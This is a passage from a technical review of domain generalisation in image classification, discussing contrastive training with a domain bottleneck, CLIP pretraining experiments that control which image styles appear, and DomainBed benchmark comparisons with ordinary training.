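| All four domains, CAD bottleneck | 96.7% ± 0.2 |
| Target withheld, CAD bottleneck | 82.6% ± 0.5 |

The bottleneck reduced the error rate from 4.1% to 3.3%, a gain not much larger than the uncertainty. Withholding the target while keeping the bottleneck raised the error rate to 17.4%, so access to the target mattered far more than the bottleneck in this test. The test did not include an encoder trained with neither the target nor a bottleneck, so it cannot show whether the bottleneck helps when the target is unknown.

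Ruan and colleagues call this the average case, but concede in a footnote that it could be close to the best case. A wide margin is a sensible default for inputs between or beyond the training data, and many other classifiers that fit the source equally well would do worse on the target.

### Which images to pair

To test whether domain-agnostic augmentations can replace labels, the researchers trained encoders with a contrastive loss and the CAD bottleneck, and varied which images counted as positives. In four of the five versions, an image's positives were other images of the same class. In the fifth, they were copies of the same image with cropping and colour changes. All encoders had access to images from every domain.

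| Positives | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|
| Same class, any domain | 96.7% | 84.7% |
| Same class, linked through one fixed domain | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Same class, each cross-domain pair kept with probability 10% | 96.6% | not reported |
| Same class, same domain | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| Altered copies of the same image | 61.7% | 57.5% |

On PACS, using pairs from any domain worked exactly as well as training directly on the labels. The researchers used the labels to form the pairs, which makes this result less surprising.

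Keeping 10% of the cross-domain pairs worked almost as well as keeping all of them, which suggests that an augmentation need only be roughly domain-agnostic. However, if the seven classes were equally common, more than a quarter of the remaining positives still came from another domain. Each batch contained 28 images from each domain, so an image would have had three same-class partners from its own domain and twelve from the others, of which 1.2 were kept on average.

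The very low accuracy with altered copies does not isolate the effect of domain-agnostic augmentation, because same-domain pairs are not domain-agnostic either and they reached 96.2% on PACS. The two versions differ in whether the pairs reveal the class, which probably explains much of the 34-point difference. Training on altered copies also lowered source accuracy on PACS, from 96.9% to 90.1%. On VLCS, source accuracy hardly changed (86.6% against 84.6%) while target accuracy fell by 27 points, so the problem there was mainly poor transfer to the target domain.

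The clearest test of the theory is to compare same-class pairs from any domain with same-class pairs from one domain, because both use the labels. The two differed by only half a point on PACS, which is within the uncertainty, but by seven points on VLCS.

### Why same-domain pairs can look harmless

In the worst-case version of the test, same-domain pairs gave what Ruan and colleagues call terrible results on PACS, in contrast to the 96.2% average above. To see how both can be true, suppose the encoder gives photographs and sketches almost unrelated codes, and a positive score means "dog".

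| Image | Code | Score $z_1-z_2$ | Score $z_1-z_2-z_3+z_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Cat photograph | (0, 1, 0, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Dog sketch | (0.1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Cat sketch | (0, 0.1, 0, 1) | −0.1 | 0.9 |

Both scores are the same for every photograph, so photographs give no reason to prefer one predictor to the other. A support vector machine trained on photographs uses $z_1-z_2$, because $z_3$ and $z_4$ are always zero in photographs and it keeps unneeded weights at zero. It classifies every sketch correctly because dog sketches slightly resemble dog photographs. The other predictor gets every sketch wrong. If the encoder gave sketches and photographs of the same animal the same code, no such predictor could exist.

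With same-domain pairs, the contrastive loss never compares a sketch with a photograph, so this resemblance depends on chance or earlier training. ImageNet training may already have placed dog sketches a little closer to dog photographs than to cat photographs. Ruan and colleagues suspect that the small gap on PACS is particular to that dataset. On VLCS, same-domain pairs also gave much less consistent results than pairs from any domain (±2.3 against ±0.4), as we would expect if training did not fix how the domains align.

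### Target inputs without target labels

The PACS experiment withheld both the target images and their labels from the encoder, so it cannot show which of them mattered. In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) pre-trained a network on unlabelled source and target images, using contrastive learning with crops and colour changes, and then trained it further on labelled source images. The table gives target accuracy on two of their benchmarks. One of them, Living-17, has 17 groups of living things, with different subtypes in the source and the target.

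| Method | Uses target images | DomainNet (40 classes) | Living-17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 37.7% | 63.3% |
| DANN | Yes | 45.8% | 71.3% |
| Contrastive pre-training | Yes | 44.9% | 75.1% |

All three methods used the same strong augmentations. Adding unlabelled images from other related domains raised the accuracy of contrastive pre-training to 51.7% on DomainNet and 82.0% on Living-17. Unlabelled target images can therefore help a good deal, though these experiments did not measure how much more labels would have helped.

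The result for crops and colour changes is much better than in the PACS experiment. Shen and colleagues also updated the whole network on source labels after pre-training, while Ruan and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only a linear classifier. The 61.7% on PACS therefore does not show how well standard augmentations work in general.

The pre-trained features were not domain-invariant. On DomainNet, a classifier could identify the domain from them with 8% error, compared with 14% for DANN's features. Shen and colleagues attribute the good transfer to how augmentations connect groups of images. A small crop of a clock photograph may look like part of a clock sketch or of a butterfly photograph, but is less likely to look like part of a butterfly sketch, which differs in both class and style. In a simplified model with this pattern of connections, they prove that contrastive training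 encodes class and domain in separate directions, so a linear classifier trained on one domain also works on the other.

Shen and colleagues tested this explanation by pre-training on only part of Living-17. Removing the images that best connect the domains (those whose domain is hardest to predict) lowered target accuracy by 4 to 16% compared with removing images at random. This result is consistent with the theorem of Ruan and colleagues, because the theorem concerns the worst source-optimal predictor and Shen and colleagues measured only the predictor that training produced.

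### Fewer domains, or the wrong ones

Withholding the target also left the PACS encoder with three training domains instead of four. A fairer control would have dropped another domain and kept the target. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* addresses a related problem by keeping the total number of training examples fixed as domains are added.

*Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) trained models on one, two or three source domains from PACS, OfficeHome and Digits-DG, and on six domains created by mixing styles, always without the target domain. The gap between target error and source training error usually shrank as domains were added. The exceptions were photographs in PACS, where results fluctuated, and clip art in OfficeHome, where the number of domains made little difference. Some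 of the drop on PACS could therefore come from training on one fewer domain.

Results also depend on which domain is missing from training. In *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* (2023), adding a source domain close in style to the target improved every method tested, including ordinary training. But some methods got worse as the number of DomainNet source domains grew.

*REVELIO* (2025) removed the target more cleanly. Its models estimate how demanding a task is for the person doing it, and the four targets were a memory test, a driving application and two video games. The reference models had trained on other people doing the same task, so they too had to generalise to new people. Removing the target domain lowered the AUROC (the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) by 0.05–0.09 on three targets and by 0.47–0.48 on driving. The AUROC cannot exceed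 1, so on driving it was at most 0.53 after removal, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. More training data from the same domains had no consistent effect, and adding source domains often worsened the result on driving.

Like the PACS experiment, these results show that withholding the target domain reduces performance, but the reduction can differ by a factor of five or more between targets within one study.

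### Varying the share of target data

Two studies varied how much target data the training set contained. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) mixed images from the target scanner into the training set until they made up 10% to 50% of it. For MRI scans, adding target images changed little for models trained on images from Siemens scanners, which already worked well on other makes. It noticeably helped models trained on other makes, which had worked less well on Siemens images. Where the target had too few images, the researchers duplicated them, so a larger share did not always mean more distinct images.

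Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models on datasets of fixed size and gradually added target-domain images of the classes used in the test. In every domain except quick drawings, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of images added, so a small sample brought only a small part of the total gain. For quick drawings, the first few images helped most.

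### Later comparisons of augmentations

In *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared different kinds of contrastive pairs on OfficeHome, withholding the target domain in every case. They added the contrastive loss to standard supervised training, so every version learned the classes directly from labels.

| Pairs in the contrastive loss | Average target accuracy |
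|---|---|
| No contrastive loss | 70.6% |
| Altered copies of the same image | 68.9% |
| Same class, same domain | 70.4% |
| Same class, any domain | 71.8% |
| Same class, different domains only | 71.9% |

The ranking is the same as on PACS and VLCS, but the differences are much smaller. Labels prevented the collapse seen with altered copies on PACS, and cross-domain pairs could connect only the source domains to each other. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy from altered copies was on one target, clip art, where accuracy fell from 57.7% to 51.4%.

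Wei and colleagues also found that stronger random colour changes raised their full method's accuracy from 73.0% to 73.5% but lowered ERM's from 67.6% to 66.8%. They argue that large changes help contrastive training by making images of the same class from different domains overlap.

A small number of good pairs may be enough. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) describes earlier work in which a few hundred pairs significantly improved accuracy on new domains, while pairs made by cropping, scaling and flipping did not help.

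Generic augmentations can still work very well on some datasets. In *Connect Later*, Qu and Xie (2024) used contrastive pre-training with generic augmentations on two datasets from WILDS. At unseen hospitals, this raised accuracy on tumour patches from 65.2% to 91.4%, but on the wildlife photographs in iWildCam it raised the F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections, averaged over species) only from 30.4 to 31.2. The connections between groups of images satisfied Shen and colleagues' condition for the tumour patches and violated it for the wildlife photographs, though by a small margin (0.071 against 0.076). The comparison is also flawed because Qu and Xie pre-trained the tumour model on unlabelled tissue images, while the wildlife model's pre-training used ImageNet and no images from the target cameras.

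They also tried augmentations designed for the known differences between domains, without any pre-training. Randomly varying the stain colours of the source slides gave 90.5% accuracy at the unseen hospitals, almost as high as with pre-training. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from other training cameras raised the wildlife score to 36.1. Combining these augmentations with pre-training gave 94.9% accuracy at the hospitals and a wildlife score of 36.9. The augmentations on their own used no target images, but the engineer had to know in advance that stain colours differ between hospitals and backgrounds differ between cameras.

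## Pretraining experiments on partial domain coverage

CLIP recognises sketches and paintings far better than models trained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs. CLIP may have learned from photographs what a drawn dog looks like, or its 400 million training images may have included many drawn dogs. The experiments in the previous section cannot distinguish these explanations if they start from a network pretrained on data that includes the target domain. OpenAI's training set is proprietary, so researchers have trained their own CLIP models on data whose domains they control.

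### Data or language supervision

The first systematic study was *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). It tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the choice of images, the training captions, the text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

A model that is more accurate on ordinary photographs usually does better on unusual images too. To allow for this, Fang and colleagues measured effective robustness:

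$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big).$$

The function $\beta$, fitted to models trained on ImageNet, gives the expected accuracy on the shifted test set. For example, an ImageNet-trained model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet typically reaches about 63% on ImageNetV2, a later re-collection of the same classes. A model with 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 therefore has an effective robustness of about 6 points.

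To isolate the effect of captions, the researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, tags and descriptions of 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained some models on these captions and others on the class labels. On most distribution-shift tests, the two groups had about the same effective robustness, and both had far less than OpenAI's CLIP.

Fang and colleagues then used about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce robustness. They took a network trained on the images alone, with altered copies of each image as positives, and fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose title or description contained exactly one ImageNet class name, which served as the label. This network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. They argue that captions help mainly by making it easy to assemble a varied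 training set without consistent class labels.

The other possible causes explained little of the effective robustness. Earlier work had shown that training on a random subset lowers accuracy but not effective robustness. Changing the prompts raised effective robustness no more than mixing a model's predictions with random guesses did. Contrastive training on ImageNet images alone produced little or no effective robustness.

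The caption experiment was small, and the models trained on the full captions reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, so the result cannot rule out a benefit from captions at a much larger scale. The study also did not determine which property of the web images matters. It could be the variety of their photographs, or simply that they include drawings.

### A web dataset without renditions

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) separated two possible reasons for CLIP's success on test images in other styles: it can generalise to a new style, or it saw that style in training. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers had removed the images most similar to the test images from a web dataset, and CLIP still did well. But at least 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions remained, so the model had still seen the style of the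 test images.

This time they removed the whole domain.

1. They started from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and used a version with near-duplicates removed, which left about 200 million.
2. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. An image with fine-grained texture counted as natural, and one with flat or simplified texture as a rendition.
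3. They trained domain classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and set the thresholds so that 98% of the images accepted in a validation set were correct.
4. They applied the classifiers to the full collection. This gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, and they left out the rest.

With the strict threshold, the classifier found only 41% of the natural images in the validation set. On a separate test set, 95% of the images it accepted as natural were natural, so the natural-only dataset probably still contains some renditions or mixed images. These would make a model trained on the dataset look better at generalising than it is.

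The standard test sets also needed cleaning. For example, the researchers counted 101 natural images among 1,000 images from DomainNet's painting domain. They ran the classifiers on all the test sets and kept only images that clearly belonged to the intended domain.

They then trained CLIP from scratch on several datasets of 57 million images each. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned tests. The rendition column covers seven test sets, including sketches, paintings, clip art and quick drawings.

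| Training data | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Swapping in 13 million renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. The random sample did almost as well, although by the classifiers' estimates only 8–14% of it was renditions. It also contained many ambiguous images, whose effect the study did not examine. The mixed datasets excluded ambiguous images, so clear renditions are enough to restore the accuracy.

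Mayilvahanan and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that training on web-scale data merely creates an illusion of generalisation. The tests have at least 200 classes, so guessing would give at most 0.5% accuracy, but a model that had seen almost no renditions reached 17.8%. It had learned something from photographs that carries over to drawings, though much less than CLIP's usual scores suggest.

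The study did not control which objects appear in each dataset. If some objects appear on the web mostly in drawings, removing the drawings also removes those objects. But missing objects are unlikely to explain a gap of 22 points, because the natural-only model was slightly better than the random-sample model on photographs, and the photograph tests cover largely the same classes.

### A stable ratio and the best mixture

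To test whether a larger natural-only dataset would close the gap, the researchers trained pairs of models on 4, 16, 30, 45 and 57 million images, one on natural images only and the other on a random web sample of the same size. At every size, the ratio of the natural-only model's accuracy to the other model's was around 1 or higher on natural tests and about 0.4 on most rendition tests.

Adding photographs improved performance on drawings, but adding ordinary web data improved it more. Because the ratio between the two models' scores stayed constant, the difference between them grew with more data. For example, if the web-sample model improves from 20% to 40%, the natural-only model improves from 8% to 16%, and the difference doubles from 12 to 24 points.

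Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same ratio at larger scales. However, they tested only one network design, a small vision transformer, over a fourteenfold range of dataset sizes, and OpenAI's dataset was seven times larger than their largest. The ratio also cannot stay constant if the natural-only model keeps improving, because the other model's accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

They also varied the proportion of renditions while keeping the total number of images fixed, but they report the best proportion inconsistently. In the main text, it lies between one rendition for every three natural images and equal numbers of both. In a figure caption, it lies between equal numbers and three renditions for every natural image, so the two ranges overlap only at equal numbers. The accuracies in the table above do not show which range is correct. The dataset with 16 million renditions, about one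 for every 2.6 natural images, was still slightly better overall than the one with 13 million, so the best proportion could lie in either range.

Another experiment added renditions to natural-image datasets of different sizes. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Features learned from natural images are therefore useful for renditions, but the model needs to train on some renditions to use those features well.

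### Four mixtures and fifteen test classes

Kempf and colleagues worked on a smaller scale and controlled the object classes as well as the domains. Most of their training data was a base set of captioned photographs, usually Fang and colleagues' captioned ImageNet images. They added DomainNet images in various styles to this base set.

They set aside 15 of DomainNet's 345 classes for testing, among them lion, banana, saxophone and traffic light. In each experiment, one style was the target. A model saw images of the 15 test classes in that style and had to choose among all 345 class names. The test never changed, and the researchers kept the training sets comparable in size. Four training mixtures differed in what they covered:

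- **Natural images only**, with all classes.
- **Other styles**: natural images and all classes in every style except the target.
- **Partial target**: natural images and the other 330 classes in the target style.
- **Other styles and partial target**: both additions together.

For comparison, they also trained models on the last mixture plus the 15 test classes in the target style. The table gives accuracy averaged over three runs.

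| Training mixture | Clip art | Infographic | Painting | Quick drawing | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 20.3% | 11.8% | 34.1% | 0.8% | 19.5% |
| Other styles | 27.4% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 4.8% | 30.1% |
| Partial target | 17.1% | 10.8% | 31.4% | 2.0% | 19.2% |
| Other styles and partial target | 27.6% | 12.7% | 34.6% | 1.7% | 28.1% |
| Same, with the test classes | 36.6% | 18.8% | 41.8% | 51.5% | 44.3% |

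Training on other styles raised accuracy on sketches by more than ten points, even though the training data included no sketches from DomainNet. This is domain generalisation in the strict sense. Accuracy also improved on clip art, but hardly on infographics and not at all on paintings.

The choice of styles also matters. When the researchers added styles one at a time, clip art and paintings helped most with sketches, while infographics and quick drawings did little or slightly reduced accuracy. Sketches, in turn, helped most with clip art.

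Direct coverage was still much better. Including sketches of the test classes raised accuracy from 28.1% to 44.3%. Once the test classes were covered, adding other styles no longer helped. Without the other styles in training, the model reached 50.3% on sketches and was also more accurate in the other four styles. The total dataset size was fixed, so the other styles presumably took the place of target images.

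Adding other styles helped less when the base dataset was larger. With CC12M, a set of some ten million captioned web images, the "natural only" model reached 48.3% on sketches, and adding other styles raised this to 51.2%. CC12M itself contains many sketches and clip-art images, the same contamination that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in LAION.

### Why sketches of other classes did not help

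Adding sketches of 330 classes to the training data slightly lowered accuracy on sketches of the remaining 15 classes, from 30.1% to 28.1%, although one would expect it to help. The drop is not large relative to the variation between runs (standard deviations of 1.4 and 0.8), and accuracy rose slightly for clip art and paintings. But when the rest of the training data consisted only of natural images, adding part of the target style lowered accuracy in four of the five styles.

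Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was using an image's style as a shortcut to its class. Every sketch in the training data belongs to one of the 330 classes, so the model can learn that a sketch is never a lion. At test time, it can choose any of the 345 names, but it may label a sketched lion as a tiger because the training data included sketched tigers. Style is then misleading evidence about class, as stain colour was at hospitals A and B.

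They tested this by replacing the sketches with sketches of classes outside the 345, which the model could not choose at test time. The added data still contained no sketches of the test classes. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9% with the other styles present, and from 19.2% to 27.1% without them.

The replacement sketches came from another dataset, so they may have differed in more than their classes. The shortcut explanation is more convincing after a further experiment, in which the researchers trained on both kinds of sketches and removed the overlapping classes in steps. Accuracy rose at nearly every step. Ordinary classifiers trained on labels had the same weakness, reaching 27.4% with no sketches, 22.2% with sketches of the 330 classes and 30.1% with sketches of outside classes.

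To avoid the shortcut this way, an engineer must know which classes users will ask about. This is often impossible with CLIP, because its users can type in any class name.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied more generally when a model can handle new combinations of familiar concepts. In controlled experiments, what helped was more varied data, not simply more data. As training covered more combinations, the models developed representations in which concepts add up. If the representation of a sketched lion is a "lion" vector plus a "sketch" vector, then

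$$z_{\text{lion, sketch}}=z_{\text{lion, photo}}+z_{\text{cat, sketch}}-z_{\text{cat, photo}},$$

so three familiar combinations determine the fourth. Uselis and colleagues prove that with this structure a few combinations are enough for perfect generalisation. CLIP and DINO, a model trained on images alone, did better than chance on new combinations but far from perfectly, which suggests that they have this structure only in part.

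### The failure on quick drawings

Quick drawings are rough doodles made of a few lines. The model trained on the other styles and on quick drawings of 330 classes classified quick drawings of those classes with 50.7% accuracy, but reached only 1.7% on the 15 classes whose quick drawings were left out of training.

The captions were one possible cause. About half of the DomainNet captions named the style ("a doodle of a lion"), which may have led the model to represent doodles separately from other images. Doodles formed a separate cluster in the model's final representations. Another model, trained on captions that never mentioned style, represented doodles much closer to the other images, but its accuracy on the unseen classes was only 0.7%.

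Aligning the domains did not place the unseen classes correctly, which is a practical example of the problem that Zhao and colleagues constructed in theory. The captions were domain-agnostic, since they used the same phrases for every style. But the theory of Ruan and colleagues requires every class to occur in every domain during training, and the captions could not make up for the missing doodles of lions.

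Kempf and colleagues then looked for differences inside the network. In each layer, they estimated how much setting each neuron's output to zero would change the prediction, and kept the 10% with the largest effect. They linked each of these neurons to the three earlier ones that influenced it most. The resulting graph, called a circuit, is a rough map of how the model recognises one class in one style.

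Circuits for the same class in different styles had an average similarity of 0.268 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.218 when one style was quick drawing. Quick drawings also shared fewer important neurons with other styles, and their representations in the intermediate layers were less similar. A separate circuit for quick drawings would explain the results, because it could work for the classes it was trained on without being able to use what the model learned about other classes from photographs.

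A second analysis compared models that generalised well with models that did not. The researchers decomposed the final representations into thousands of simpler features and, for each class, counted how many of the most important features two styles shared. Adding other styles to the training data raised this overlap by 7.1 percentage points for clip art and 4.1 for sketches. Accuracy in these models also rose more for clip art (6.5 points) than for sketches (2.9).

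Kempf and colleagues conclude that sharing features and circuits is crucial for generalisation. Their evidence is a correlation that rests mainly on one failing style. They did not test whether forcing a model to share circuits improves its accuracy on unseen doodles.

### What captions add when the images stay the same

Language could still provide a separate benefit. Kempf and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures, using class labels instead of captions.

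| Training mixture | Clip art, CLIP | Clip art, classifier | Sketch, CLIP | Sketch, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 20.3% | 17.6% | 19.5% | 15.0% |
| Other styles | 27.4% | 30.8% | 30.1% | 27.4% |
| Partial target | 17.1% | 13.2% | 19.2% | 12.0% |
| Other styles and partial target | 27.6% | 25.0% | 28.1% | 22.2% |

CLIP did better in most of these comparisons, and its advantage was largest when the training data covered part of the target style. But when the training data included the other styles and none of the target style, as is usual in domain generalisation, the classifier was more accurate on four of the five styles, all except sketches. The researchers suggest that rich captions may explain CLIP's overall advantage, but the two kinds of models also differed in their losses and training settings.

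Xue and colleagues make the strongest theoretical case for captions. In one of their models, each kind of object has a real feature and a misleading one, such as the shape of a tree and its green leaves. A caption always mentions the object's real feature and mentions each other feature with probability $\pi$. Contrastive training then gives perfect accuracy after the shift if $\pi$ exceeds

$$\frac{1}{\beta^2(m-1)}\left(\alpha^2\cdot\frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta}-1\right),$$

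and at most 50% if it is lower. Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the misleading feature, $\beta$ is how strongly the features of one kind of object appear in pictures of others, and $m$ is the number of kinds. With $\alpha=2$, $\beta=0.5$ and 101 kinds of objects, captions must mention each extra feature at least 44% of the time. With only 11 kinds the threshold is 4.4, which no probability can reach, so even complete captions would not be guaranteed to work.

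They also tested their theory on digits with coloured backgrounds. In training, 99.5% of the digits 0–4 had a blue background and 99.5% of the digits 5–9 had a red one, while the test backgrounds had random colours. Simulated captions that specified the exact variant of the digit made the model much more robust, but specifying the exact shade of the background made almost no difference.

On real images, replacing captions with bare class labels reduced robustness. However, that experiment trained only a small network on top of frozen, pretrained encoders, whose training data may have included the test domains. CLIP-style training was also less accurate than supervised training on ordinary images, so the two had similar accuracy on the shifted tests.

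*Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) contrasts the result of Fang and colleagues with another 2022 study. In that study, models trained on captions transferred better than models trained on images alone when the dataset was large and the captions were descriptive and consistent. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) added two forms of language guidance to the training of image classifiers. Both improved transfer from TinyImageNet, a small image dataset, to harder variants of ImageNet, including one of artistic renditions.

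The two positions are compatible. With the images held fixed, good captions can make a model somewhat more robust. On sketches, CLIP beat the classifiers by 2.7 to 7.2 points. Adding other styles to natural images improved CLIP's performance by 10.6 points, and covering the test classes in the target style improved it by another 14.2. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments, which all used captions, adding renditions improved performance by 23 points.

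### New distortions and larger models

Having similar images in the pretraining data does not guarantee accurate classification on a new domain. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) examined CLIP models after further training on source domains. For each target image, they found the most similar image in LAION-400M, but this similarity predicted accuracy only weakly. How closely CLIP had matched the image to its class name before the further training was a much better predictor. Accuracy was close to zero for the worst-matched images and nearly perfect for the best-matched.

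Teterwak and colleagues infer that performance depends on how well the model learned the data, not merely on whether similar data were present. Part of this correlation is unsurprising, because CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with class names, so a good match usually means the model could already classify the image.

Retraining a large model without one domain takes a lot of compute, so *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) uses an unlearning technique to make CLIP forget certain domains. It also warns that forcing a pretrained model's representations to be fully invariant could destroy useful features learned from many domains. Its proposed method trains the model to recognise domains while keeping that information out of its classifications.

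Another approach is to create images that the web is unlikely to contain. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six artificial distortions, including one that rebuilds a photograph from small tiles of other pictures and one that breaks it into bent vertical lines. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, the distorted images were about 70 from web data, compared with about 40 for those of an older test based on blur, noise and similar effects.

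They tested 58 vision models, and also GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, on sorting the distorted images into 16 classes. Nineteen people did the same task in a laboratory. The best model and the best person performed about equally well on three of the distortions, and the best model did much better on the other three. Choosing the best of so many models for each distortion favours the models somewhat, but people had been far ahead on tests of this kind a few years earlier.

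Large models can therefore handle some kinds of images they have almost certainly never seen, which is evidence against the view that their robustness is only an illusion. Distorted photographs are easier than drawings in one respect, because parts of the original photograph often remain visible.

Coverage still made a large difference. Li and colleagues took a model pre-trained on about two billion web images and trained it further on 336,000 images with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy across the distortions rose from 57% to 88%. On the hardest distortion, in which patches of other images cover the object, it rose from 25% to 67%.

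## Benchmark comparisons with ordinary training

Unlike the pretraining experiments, which varied the data and mostly kept the training method the same, benchmark comparisons fix the datasets and test whether a method designed for domain generalisation beats ERM. For years nobody could tell from the published numbers whether such methods did, because each paper used its own networks, augmentations and way of choosing settings.

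### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare fourteen methods under the same conditions. The methods included ERM, GroupDRO, IRM, V-REx and several that match feature distributions, such as DANN and CORAL. The datasets were the five image collections from the first section, ColoredMNIST, and RotatedMNIST, in which each domain shows handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. Every method started from the same ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and used the same augmentations, except on the two digit datasets.

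For each method and each choice of target domain, the test went as follows.

1. Split every domain into 80% and 20%.
2. Train 20 networks on the larger parts of the source domains, each with randomly drawn settings, such as the learning rate and the weight of any penalty.
3. Choose one of the 20 by a fixed rule.
4. Measure its accuracy on the larger part of the target domain.

The researchers ran the whole study three times with new random choices, which meant training 58,000 networks. They compared three rules for step 3:

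- **Source validation** picks the network with the highest accuracy on the held-back source images.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** leaves out each source domain in turn, picks the settings that do best on the omitted domains, and retrains on all the sources.
- **Oracle selection** picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-back images from the target.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the seven datasets.

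| Method | Source validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| DANN | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| V-REx | 65.6% | 60.6% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| GroupDRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any of the model-selection rules. However, their own results put CORAL 1.8 points ahead under leave-one-domain-out validation, though they found no statistically significant improvement over ERM anywhere. With only three repetitions, they could have missed small real differences. They also stress that their negative result holds only for the setting they tested.

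The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. On the five image collections, replacing a ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average accuracy from 58.0% to 63.3%.

The near-ties are also not very surprising, because most of the methods add a penalty to the ordinary loss and are nearly the same as ERM when the penalty's weight is close to zero. If the penalty does not help, a search over settings can select a weight near zero.

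### Selection as target information

The way settings are chosen can decide the result of a comparison. In the original ColoredMNIST experiment, ERM was more accurate than IRMv1 on the training domains but far less accurate on the target, so an engineer who selects by accuracy on the training domains would choose the ERM network, which relies on colour.

The same problem appeared in DomainBed. With source validation, IRM averaged 52.0% accuracy on ColoredMNIST and ERM 51.5%. With oracle selection, IRM rose to 67.7% and ERM to only 57.8%. IRM had produced some networks that largely ignored colour, but finding them required target labels.

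Oracle selection extracts far less information from those labels than training on them would, since picking one of 20 networks conveys at most $\log_2 20\approx4.3$ bits about the target. But the learner may need only one bit, such as whether to rely on colour or shape. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed this situation, in which a few labelled target examples are enough to choose between feature maps that source data cannot distinguish.

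Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark domain generalisation, and ask researchers to label such results clearly. Of the other two rules, source validation assumes that the target resembles the sources, while leave-one-domain-out validation assumes that sources and target come from a common distribution of domains. The second assumption is closer to the real task, but leave-one-domain-out validation gave a lower average accuracy than source validation for all fourteen methods.

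The effect of the selection rule depends on the dataset. Oracle selection raised ERM's accuracy by 6.3 points on ColoredMNIST and 6.9 on TerraIncognita. On each of the other five datasets, accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points.

### CLIP with a domain bottleneck

Ruan and colleagues tested their CAD bottleneck on DomainBed's five image collections, this time training the encoder without target-domain data. In one version they trained a ResNet-50 as DomainBed does. In the others they froze a CLIP model, trained a small network on top, and then fitted a linear classifier to the source domains. The two CLIP models were a modified ResNet-50 and a larger vision transformer.

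The table gives target accuracy with oracle selection. The last row is a reference for which the encoder also trained on the target domain.

| Training | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, without CLIP | 77.6% | 86.7% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 41.3% |
| CAD, without CLIP | 78.0% | 87.3% | 67.0% | 53.5% | 41.5% |
| Large CLIP | 80.7% | 93.7% | 79.6% | 36.9% | 52.8% |
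| Large CLIP with CAD | 81.6% | 94.9% | 80.0% | 40.6% | 53.7% |
| Large CLIP with CAD, all domains | 86.8% | 97.2% | 86.3% | 76.5% | 66.7% |

Without CLIP, the bottleneck performed about as well as ERM. The researchers selected a weight of only 0.00001 for its penalty, so the method was nearly the same as ERM.

Starting from CLIP changed accuracy much more than adding the bottleneck did. It raised accuracy by 13 points on OfficeHome and lowered it by 16 points on TerraIncognita. Ruan and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training data did not cover pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. Freezing the encoder may also have lowered accuracy, since ERM could adapt its whole network to such pictures.

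With CLIP, the benefit of the bottleneck depended on the selection rule. The next table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The baseline for the small model is the same added network trained without a bottleneck. The researchers did not run that control for the large model, so its baseline is unmodified CLIP.

| Model and selection rule | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
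|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CLIP, oracle | +1.0 | +0.8 | +1.3 | −0.2 | +2.0 |
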